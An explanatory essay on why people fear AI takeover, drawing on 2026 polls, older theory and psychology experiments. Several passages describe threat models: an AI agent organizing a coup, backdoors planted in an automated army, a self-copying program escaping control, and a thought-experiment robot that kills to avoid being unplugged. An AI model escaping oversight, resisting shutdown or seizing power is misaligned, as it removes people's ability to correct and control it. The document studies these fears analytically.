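# Why people fear an AI takeover: the explanations and the evidence for them

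## What fear of an AI takeover is, and what would explain it

Fear of an AI takeover is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. The idea is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who raised it early. The worry long ago spread beyond specialists and science fiction. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Writers disagree about where the worry comes from, partly because people who voice it do not all mean the same thing.

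*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story about a new poll, quoted Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He worried mainly about jobs, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He said of his own position, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

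Theusch could be expressing a fear of machines that turn on people. He could also be afraid of unemployment, and mention the film because it is the most vivid example he has. Or he could be complaining about power, since other people will decide what happens to trucking without asking him. His last remark, that AI is "going to evolve", suggests a fourth worry, that no one is deciding at all. The quotation doesn't show which of these he meant, and he might well agree with all of them.

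Other interviews are similar. In April 2026 the polling firm YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 US adults what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One woman over 55 began by talking about AI that writes its own code, then immediately said she did not want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman determining how my government should act". The participants had volunteered, so their answers are weak evidence about the country as a whole, and the question made them more likely to talk about company leaders. Even so, she talked about AI and its owners as if they were one subject.

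Survey questions can hide which kind of takeover people fear. When 69 percent of respondents to Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) said that "AI dominating humans" concerned them, some may have imagined a machine that disobeys people, and others scheduling software that does exactly what an employer wants. About eight in ten adults in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported wanted the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Unlike a machine revolt, AI controlled by five executives would technically meet that demand, though perhaps not in the way respondents intended.

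The way a study asks about fears also affects which ones it finds. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) had 330 US participants write down their hopes and fears, then choose between pairs of statements adapted from interviews with prominent AI figures. When participants used their own words, they wrote most often about lost jobs. In the paired choices, preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth of 40 statements, and keeping its power out of a few hands ranked ninth. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution that the great majority of survey questions measure what people think about AI, which differs from what they feel about it, including fear.

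### Takeover and its neighbours

In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves hold control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 military coup as a comparison and describes a scenario in which an AI agent organises a similar seizure of power by remote coordination. Bengio and colleagues use the related term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This term is a little broader, since a program that copied itself from server to server could escape human control without governing anyone. They also describe a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens, even though no system has seized power. Theusch's remark about AI evolving on its own would fit this passive form quite well.

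Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. A program that beat every grandmaster at chess might qualify if it also planned better than any general and argued better than any lawyer, but not if it could only play chess. Takeover stories usually feature a superintelligence, although the definition of a takeover does not require one.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, which can happen without malice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

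In misuse, by contrast, people deliberately use AI to harm or control others. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a man in his forties gives the example of a criminal who fakes someone's voice and face, then steals that person's identity or frames them for saying something they never said.

Concentration of power means that a few companies, officials or individuals gain control over others. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a small group with highly advanced AI could carry one out without them. The group might be corporate or governmental. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes companies that control systems people need to take part in society from states that use AI for surveillance and automated administration. In all these cases, the technology may do exactly what its operators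 want. Concentration is not automatically a catastrophe, and according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

These terms overlap. Someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control, and the result would be misuse that ends in a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways people might capture an automated army, including hidden backdoors and instructions that insiders plant in its software. If officers planted the instructions and ended up in charge, the result would be a concentration of power, but a misaligned AI system that planted them for its own ends could use the same army to take over. Civilians might be unable to tell which had happened.

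### Cause, object and justification

Definitions clarify what people might be afraid of, but not how they came to be afraid or whether the fear is reasonable. Debates about AI often confuse these questions.

Suppose a woman watches a film about a plane crash and then dreads her flight the following week. The film caused her fear, but the object of the fear, meaning what she is afraid of, is her own plane crashing. Whether the fear is justified is a separate question that depends on facts such as the airline's safety record and the condition of the aircraft.

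Each of these can change without the others changing. Her brother, a mechanic, dreads the same flight because he has seen the airline's inspection records. His fear has the same object as hers but a different cause and much better grounds. A friend who watched the film with her now dreads being shut in a cabin for six hours, so the same film has caused fears of two different things. If the airline really has been skipping inspections, the woman is in danger, but she is right only by luck, because the film gave her no evidence of it.

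That last case matters most for AI. Showing that someone's fear came from *The Terminator* helps explain the fear, and may show that the person lacks good grounds for it. It doesn't show that AI systems are safe, just as tracing a fear of flying to a crash film doesn't show that the plane is airworthy. Philosophers call this kind of inference, from how people came to hold a belief to whether they should hold it, a debunking argument. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Even if experts have good reasons to worry about misaligned AI, the public may worry for other reasons, or about something else.

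People who disagree about which danger to fear can seem to disagree about how large the danger is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked respondents to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI (the chance of harm on the scale of a civilization, up to human extinction). One answered that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than evil AI destroying humanity. That answer is about companies misusing AI now, and it leaves open how likely an AI takeover is later.

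### Technology out of control, 1977 and 2017

People suspected that they had lost control of their inventions long before chatbots existed. In *Autonomous Technology*, a study in political theory, Winner (1977) used the title phrase for the belief that technology has got out of control and follows its own course, and collected many versions of it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg likened the spread of technical civilization to a biological process beyond human control. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith warned that people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, from whom Winner took the notion, held that human beings lose as much autonomy as technique gains.

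Winner found the idea "patently bizarre" on its surface and wanted to know why so many intelligent people held it. Part of the answer is that Western culture assumes people can and must control their material circumstances. When their daily experience of large technical systems no longer fits that assumption, the systems seem to be out of control. The idea was also plausible enough to serve as "a convenient receptacle for a host of contemporary anxieties". Something similar happens in the interview with Theusch, where one picture of killer robots appears alongside several troubles.

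Some of Winner's contemporaries thought his approach was mistaken. George Kateb attributed such views to a stale fear and hatred of machines. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, objected that such views hide the people in charge: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner granted that these criticisms had force, and an example in his own book supports Melman's. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner rejected the excuse but was struck by how willingly Speer's audience accepted it.

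The technology in Winner's book is largely machines, factories, bureaucracies and networks. People could feel that these had escaped their control without any AI to prompt the feeling, which counts against explanations that rest entirely on recent products or warnings. But today's fear is not necessarily the same one, because an AI agent that acted on goals its makers did not intend would be out of control in a much more literal sense than a highway system, which has no goals.

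Johnson and Verdicchio made an early attempt to sort the sources of the fear of AI in particular in *AI Anxiety* (2017), forty years after Winner. They blamed three errors. The first, which they called "sociotechnical blindness", is looking at the program and forgetting the people who build, install and maintain it and give its output meaning. They argued that imagining AI carrying on without humans is like imagining trading bots that keep a stock exchange going when nobody wants money any more and no companies stand behind the shares. The second is confusion over the word "autonomy". Engineers may apply it to a robot vacuum cleaner that moves in response to its sensors, while the public takes it to mean having free will and interests of one's own. The third is imagining where a technology will end up while ignoring the many human decisions along the way.

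Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills to avoid being unplugged and robs banks to pay for chess books. They ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" They think anxiety about AI is justified if it is directed at the people who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has had enough testing.

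*AI Anxiety* makes claims about what causes the fear (confusion), what people fear (programs, when they should fear people) and whether the fear is justified. The claim about cause has the least support. Johnson and Verdicchio examined films, books and statements by public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but did not study members of the public. They therefore identified errors that could produce the fear without showing that these errors usually do.

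Johnson and Verdicchio's case against fearing the programs also has a gap, because humans can make the decisions at every step and still get a result that none of them wanted. Researchers designed every part of the coin-collecting agent's training and still got behaviour they had not intended. The danger does not depend on free will either. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities a system would need to escape control by their outputs and effects, without assuming consciousness. People may well hand over the knife themselves by giving AI systems permission to run code, open accounts and start financial transactions. Johnson and Verdicchio concede a good deal of this, accepting that badly bounded AI can go out of human control and that switching it off will be more disruptive the more people depend on it.

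### The explanations on offer

People have proposed six explanations for the fear. The first is that people imagine AI as an evil mind, with the ambitions and grudges of a ruthless person. The second is that novels and films taught the public the story of the machine revolt before any machine was capable of one. The third is that the real worry is corporate power, and "AI" stands in for the companies that own it. The fourth is that people fear state power, because governments, or small groups inside them, could use AI to watch and coerce everyone else. The fifth is that people dread becoming unnecessary, either as workers or as the cleverest beings on the planet. The sixth and simplest is that experts and company leaders have warned of disaster and the public has believed them.

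These explanations can all be partly true, even of the same person. Fiction and expert warnings are causes of fear, companies and governments are mostly things people fear, and losing one's job can be either. Theusch could have got his idea of the danger from a film, cared about it because he drives a truck, distrusted the AI companies, and grown more worried when their heads called for a slowdown.

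The explanations conflict when someone claims that one of them accounts for most of the fear, because they then predict different things. If films caused most of it, people who never watch them should be noticeably calmer. If job loss did, the fear should rise with exposure to automation. *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, 2020), an early study of this kind, took up Johnson and Verdicchio's account and looked for the traits that go with AI anxiety. It found that general unease with technology went together with fears of job replacement and with sociotechnical illiteracy, which is similar to Johnson and Verdicchio's "blindness". It concluded that the anxiety runs along a spectrum, and that both the practical effects of automation and popular images of killer robots contribute to it. Such correlations are consistent with a mixture of causes, but they cannot show whether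 someone who fears both killer robots and losing their job feared the robots first.

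## What surveys show people are afraid of

Surveys can show how many people hold a fear and what else those people fear, but not where the fear came from. Their other fears help test the explanations. It would be hard to argue that fear of machines is really fear of the people behind them if most people who feared for human survival trusted AI companies and weren't worried about the misuse of AI.

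### The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. The poll was published on 30 September, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents.

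The September poll sampled 1,202 people, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. In Quinnipiac's national polls, live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers and speak English or Spanish. Its May poll reached 1,316 adults this way, with a margin of sampling error of 3.4 percentage points (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), so the September margin was probably about 3.5 points.

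The September poll also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33 percent chose AI agents, 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen. Seventy-four percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent trusted them a lot.

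Eighty-six percent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, also found that Americans were more willing to slow AI than to stop it.

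Support for safety standards is weak evidence that people fear a takeover, though. Since 86 percent of adults want the standards and 73 percent worry about survival, at least 13 percent want the standards without sharing that worry. They may be thinking of scams or faulty medical software.

### How many people hold both fears

The survey figures are inconsistent with a split into two camps, one afraid of machines and the other afraid of the people who use them.

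Among 100 adults who match the poll exactly, 73 are concerned about human survival and 52 worry more about humans misusing AI. Even if the 27 who are unconcerned or have no opinion were all among those 52, the other 25 would still be concerned about survival. At least 25 percent of adults therefore hold both views, and at most 52 percent do, because only 52 percent chose misuse.

For any two answers, the smallest possible overlap is the sum of their percentages minus 100, or zero if the result is negative. The largest possible overlap is the smaller of the two percentages.

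| Two answers in the September 2026 poll | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about survival (73%) and more worried about human misuse (52%) | 25% | 52% |
| Concerned about survival (73%) and little or no trust in AI leaders (74%) | 47% | 73% |
| Concerned about survival (73%) and more worried about autonomous agents (33%) | 6% | 33% |
| Very concerned about survival (38%) and more worried about human misuse (52%) | 0% | 38% |
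| Very concerned about survival (38%) and little or no trust in AI leaders (74%) | 12% | 38% |

The calculation assumes that both percentages are accurate and describe the same population, here all US adults. If sampling error had made each figure three and a half points too high, the smallest overlap between survival and misuse would fall from 25 percent to 18, and between survival and distrust from 47 percent to 40, both still well above zero. The calculation also includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned. If it included only the very concerned, the totals would be consistent with none of them having chosen misuse, though that is unlikely.

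Finding the actual overlap within these limits would require the individual answers, not just the totals. If the two views were unrelated, about 38 percent of adults would hold both (73 percent of 52 percent). People who fear for survival may be more likely to name agents as the bigger danger, which would lower the figure.

Even at the minimum, nearly half of those who chose misuse also worry about survival, so people can hold both fears. Only 33 percent named agents as the greater danger, which means at least 40 percent of adults worry about survival without putting agents first. Quinnipiac's survival question didn't specify who would be in charge of the AI, so some of these adults may have just one fear, that a person will use AI to do something that kills everyone.

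Distrust overlaps with the survival fear even more. At least 47 percent of adults have both, which is close to two-thirds of everyone concerned about survival. Trust is low in other surveys too. Gallup (2026), for example, found that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. But the large overlap doesn't mean that the companies are what people really fear. Distrust can be a good reason to fear something else, as when an airline passenger fears a crash because they distrust the pilot.

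### Concern about AI in general

A single poll can mislead because of its wording or its sample, so it helps to compare several. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five used probability samples, in which researchers choose respondents at random from the population instead of letting people volunteer. Roser shows why this matters with a poll that anyone could sign up for, in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent agreed.

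Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos each surveyed between 1,320 and 3,488 people in 2026. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended a good deal on the answers offered. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said more harm while 34 percent said more good. Strong opinions were mostly negative, with 17 percent of Ipsos's respondents calling AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent calling it extremely good.

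Roser's comparison makes it hard to attribute the public's pessimism to one pollster's wording. It provides less evidence about fear of takeover, because none of the five questions mentions takeover. Roser relies only on the September Quinnipiac poll for views on human survival.

General concern about AI also predates this autumn's warnings. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The share jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. An explanation of general concern has to account for that single jump. Chatbots came into wide use that year, and experts' warnings of extinction made headlines, so the timing doesn't show whether people became more concerned because of their experience with AI or because the warnings persuaded them.

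The pace of development worries even more people. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders covered. The pollsters questioned 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Majorities in both parties thought the pace was too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying so.

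Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October, and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that opinion worsened further. More people said that AI was moving too fast, but the sharp rises were in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and schools, and young adults drove both. Some of the worsening mood in 2026 therefore reflects concerns such as electricity, water and homework rather than fear of a takeover.

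### How the wording changes the answer

Many people have not thought hard about AI before a pollster asks. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer for that reason. When Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit people personally, a third chose "not sure".

Offering a "not sure" option seems to affect some opinions more than others. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The AP-NORC poll, which reported no comparable undecided group, found almost the same share saying "too fast" but larger shares saying the pace was about right or too slow. The polls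 were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who worry about the speed hold their view more firmly than people who are satisfied with it.

Offering a middle option can also affect the results. In a September CNN poll reported by The Yeshiva World, three-quarters of Americans said AI's rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, far above Pew's 52 percent. Pew let people say they felt both equally, which could explain much of the difference. But CNN's question also added fear and hope to concern and excitement, and its poll came three months later.

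Forced choices create a different problem because they measure how many people lean each way, not how far they lean. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the 52 to 33 result that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm, but the question can't show that. Suppose ten people score each danger out of ten. Six give misuse nine and agents eight, and the other four give misuse two and agents nine. They would pick misuse as the worse danger by six to four, yet the average score would be 6.2 for misuse and 8.4 for agents. The real public may look nothing like these ten people, but a question about which danger is worse can't rule out this pattern.

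People can be concerned about something that they think will probably never happen, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent can be consistent with the lower figures in other polls. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) used a lower bar, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

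Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and just 6 percent named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and only about 2 percent both expected extinction and listed AI. In the title, Jain concludes that they don't care, which may be too harsh. Someone who expects a catastrophe but doesn't think a vote could do anything about it might well put grocery prices first. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who felt he had no way to control AI, may be in roughly that position. Still, these answers are difficult to reconcile with widespread terror. As Dreksler and colleagues cautioned, survey questions about concern measure an attitude. A respondent may feel quite calm while expressing it.

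Survey respondents also have different things in mind when they answer questions about "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven used an Ipsos question to ask 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and a fifth disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had pictured search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic that they had never used.

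Respondents' answers depended less on what they pictured than on whether they were thinking about individuals or society. Among people who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed that the benefits were greater and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who also considered society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. The sample was small, and people explaining an answer afterwards may make their thinking sound tidier than it was. But the split would explain how someone can happily use a chatbot and still tell Quinnipiac that AI might threaten human survival, since people asked about "future AI systems" and the human species are unlikely to think about everyday uses like email.

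### What people say in their own words

Another weakness of closed questions is that they name the worry, so a person who has never thought about extinction can still say that it concerns them. Open questions leave people to bring it up themselves.

In June 2025 Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society. The 57 percent who rated them high or very high then gave their main reason in their own words. Pew sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could go into several. Of this group, 27 percent wrote about AI eroding human abilities and relationships, 18 percent about false information, 17 percent about people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent about crime and other malicious uses.

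Control is the category closest to takeover. It was the reason given by 17 percent of the 57 percent who rated the risks as high, or just under 10 percent of all adults, and some of those weren't thinking of a takeover. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* illustrates the category with a reply from a man in his sixties, who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He was complaining about slow lawmaking and didn't mention machines with plans of their own. However, Pew didn't ask for reasons from the 26 percent who rated the risks as medium, and a few of them may have had a takeover in mind.

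A much larger set of interviews had a similar result. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a version of Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries, and Claude also sorted their answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the interviewer first asked what people hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to their values. Only 6.7 percent raised what Anthropic called existential risk, which covered uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned AI as well as extinction. This ranked last among the 13 main concerns, far below unreliable answers, which ranked first at 26.7 percent. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so most could have mentioned takeover as well as a more ordinary concern.

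The categories may understate this worry. Almost 22 percent of these users were concerned about human autonomy, a category that included AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. That sounds a lot like the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe. Between 22 and 29 percent of users raised at least one of the two concerns, but that count is generous because the autonomy category also included people who simply resented having AI forced on them.

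Claude's users are not representative of people in general, and they had all found the product useful enough to keep using it. The order of the questions probably also affected the answers, because someone who has just said that they want help with paperwork will tend to think next about what could go wrong with paperwork.

Over roughly the same period, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, showing them a list of 20 possible harms and asking which worried them and how much. According to Anthropic (2026), every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents, but only job loss, dependence on AI for thinking and misinformation worried more than half. AI "going rogue" therefore worried between a quarter and a half of respondents, fewer than criminal use, surveillance and terrorism did. This survey isn't strictly comparable with the study of Claude users, because YouGov drew respondents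 from its online panel and the Claude users came from all over the world. Even so, about one Claude user in fifteen mentioned this worry unprompted, while at least one American in four reported it when it was on a list. The difference was even larger for job loss, at 9 percent of Pew's high-risk group and 64 percent of respondents shown Anthropic's list.

The open answers show that takeover is seldom the first thing people think of when they think about AI, but these gaps don't show that pollsters invent the fear. Most people asked what bothers them about driving will say traffic or the price of petrol, yet many of them will sincerely say they worry about dying in a crash if asked about it directly. Takeover may come to mind more often now, because Pew and Anthropic both collected their open answers in 2025, well before the warnings that preceded the Quinnipiac poll.

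So we need to explain both why a small minority raises the danger unprompted and why most other people agree so readily once someone else has raised it. The second group must already have some picture of AI as dangerous. Films are one likely source. Yam read Pew's open answers and found that a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. Yam thought that such films had primed people to distrust AI in a way that no film had done for smartphones. But Yam gave no count, and people who name a film may only be using it as the quickest way to describe a machine that nobody can switch off.

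## The machine imagined as an evil mind

People may picture dangerous AI as a person. According to this explanation, when a system talks and makes plans, people assume it has a mind like their own. They also assume it has motives they know from powerful humans, such as a wish to dominate, and so they fear it as they would fear a tyrant.

Writers usually offer this account to show that the fear is a mistake. But even if they are right about why people are afraid, AI could still be dangerous.

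### The argument that people are projecting

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this argument more than once. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He developed the point in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which comes from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Taken together, the two articles argue as follows:

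1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal.
2. The goal has to come from somewhere else, because being smart is different from wanting something.
3. Humans who crave power got the craving from natural selection, which shaped the brain of one competitive species of primate.
4. Engineers design AI systems, so an AI system need not have that craving, however intelligent it is.
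5. Anyone who expects a very intelligent machine to want power has therefore mistaken a fact about primates for a fact about intelligence.

Pinker found it telling that many people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. The Popular Science article describes a separate error, treating intelligence as a potion that solves any problem if there is enough of it. A machine that designed a faster chip would still need a factory, materials from all over the world and a power supply. Even a machine that wanted to take over would be helpless if people refused to cooperate.

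The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reached a similar conclusion from biology in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They describe intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws. It helped individuals among our often violent ancestors to dominate others, so people now assume that intelligence and dominance go together. Natural selection also gave every organism an instinct to survive. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems lack this instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

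LeCun and Zador argue from the behavior of other animals that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador also conclude that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case.

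Being intelligent is different from wanting power, and most researchers who fear a takeover accept this. It is harder to conclude from this that AI systems won't seek power, because evolution is only one possible source of such behaviour. Chatbots learn by imitating text written by humans, who did evolve, and much of that text is about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. They might pick up some of these patterns without having evolved themselves.

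Some of Pinker's supporting claims are also outdated. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, and he described each existing system as an idiot savant. Several companies now openly say they are building it, and a single chatbot can translate, write software and describe photographs.

Another weakness of the argument as an explanation of public fear is that neither article offers evidence about the public. LeCun and Zador write that power-hungry robots seem to worry people most, but in recent surveys job loss and criminal use of AI each worried more people than rogue AI did.

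### Whether people see minds in machines

Psychologists have tested parts of the explanation by studying mind perception, the judgment that something can feel (which they call "experience") or can plan and act ("agency"). According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people generally see some mind in AI systems, but less experience than agency. In one earlier study, participants put a social robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's. In another, people rated eight real machines, including Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as having less agency than a frog.

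Those machines were much simpler than today's chatbots. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 US adults how likely it was that any AI system could perceive and feel. The median answer was 5 percent for 2024, 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100. The median answers from the 582 AI researchers also surveyed were 1, 25 and 70 percent. So most people did not think the chatbots they used were conscious. The explanation could still apply to their fear of future machines, or to a quick reaction that differs from their considered opinion.

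There is better evidence that people who hear that an AI has one mental ability assume it has others. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults, who read about an invented assistant called Corion. In the first experiment, half the participants read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. For example, when a cool breeze came in, Corion turned itself on, dropped its calculations and began reading about wind. The other half read that Corion could do none of this.

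Participants who read about the independent Corion rated its ability to feel and sense about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read the other description, though neither description mentioned feelings. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion had feelings rated its independence about 37 points higher than people who read that it had none. These effects were much smaller in the later experiments, where the descriptions explicitly addressed both abilities.

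When a machine acts on its own, people do seem to infer that it feels, much as the explanation requires. But the researchers didn't ask whether Corion wanted to rule anyone, so it remains untested whether people who think a machine has a mind also think it has a tyrant's motives.

### Whether a mind makes a machine frightening

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, studied why humanlike robots make people uneasy. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, they showed 120 people a twelve-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its childlike face, and others saw only the wiring at the back of its head. Those who saw the face were slightly more uneasy, averaging 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.32 for the others. People who thought Kaspar could feel pain and fear were more uneasy, but unease was unrelated to how they rated its ability to plan.

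The next experiment removed the face. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer that was simply powerful, or could plan ahead and act independently, or could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Average unease was 1.22 for the powerful computer, 1.36 for the one that planned and 3.27 for the one that felt. In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man instead. A man who could feel nothing disturbed them more than one who couldn't plan. Gray and Wegner concluded that people expect humans to have feelings and machines to lack them, and become uneasy when either expectation fails.

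This finding fits poorly with the evil-mind explanation. A computer that plans ahead and acts independently has much of what a takeover would require, yet it hardly bothered anyone. People were bothered by a computer with emotions, even though the emotions gave it no extra power. However, the participants rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, and people can find something creepy, such as an old doll, without expecting it to hurt them.

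Pauketat and colleagues asked about harm instead, using statements such as one that AI may harm future generations. Their results were nearly the reverse.

| Experiment | People | Effect of the machine acting on its own | Effect of the machine having feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Wegner, supercomputer | 45 | No clear change in unease | Unease about two points higher out of 5 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, first | 254 | Perceived harm about half a point higher out of 7 | Not tested |
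| Pauketat and colleagues, second | 256 | Not tested | Perceived harm about half a point higher out of 7 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, third | 741 | Perceived harm slightly higher | No clear change |
| Pauketat and colleagues, fourth | 1,451 | Perceived harm very slightly higher | No clear change |

Independence raised perceived harm every time the researchers tested it, though in the largest experiment it accounted for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in answers. Feelings raised perceived harm in one of three tests, and the researchers suspect this was because participants assumed a machine with feelings would also act on its own. Reading about an independent Corion also made people more inclined to treat AI well, which isn't how people normally respond to someone they fear will seize power. They may have felt sorry for Corion, since all the participants had read that its boss blamed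 it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring belief in an evil machine. It studied conspiracy beliefs about AI, including the belief that AI intentionally collects information in order to control humanity. In one experiment, 400 Americans read about a banking chatbot that either did or didn't need information from its users, and that served either the users or the bank. Conspiracy beliefs averaged 2.59 on a seven-point scale when the chatbot needed users' information and 3.13 when it didn't. Serving the bank instead of the users raised them by about as much, from 2.60 to 3.10. All four averages were below the scale's midpoint, so the typical participant didn't believe in a plot.

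The same participants also rated how much such technology threatened society. That rating rose from 2.80 to 3.35 when the chatbot served the bank, but only from 2.98 to 3.19 when it was independent. The ratings apparently depended more on whom the chatbot served than on whether it could act alone.

An earlier survey of 300 people by Zhao and colleagues bears more directly on Pinker's claim. If people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, those who think AI is more intelligent should be more suspicious of it. But the correlation between suspicion and seeing AI as intelligent was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.32 for seeing AI as independent. Belief in plots by AI also had a correlation of 0.78 with belief in plots by people who use AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who suspect AI usually suspect the people who use it too, so it is difficult to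 attribute their suspicion to an imagined machine mind.

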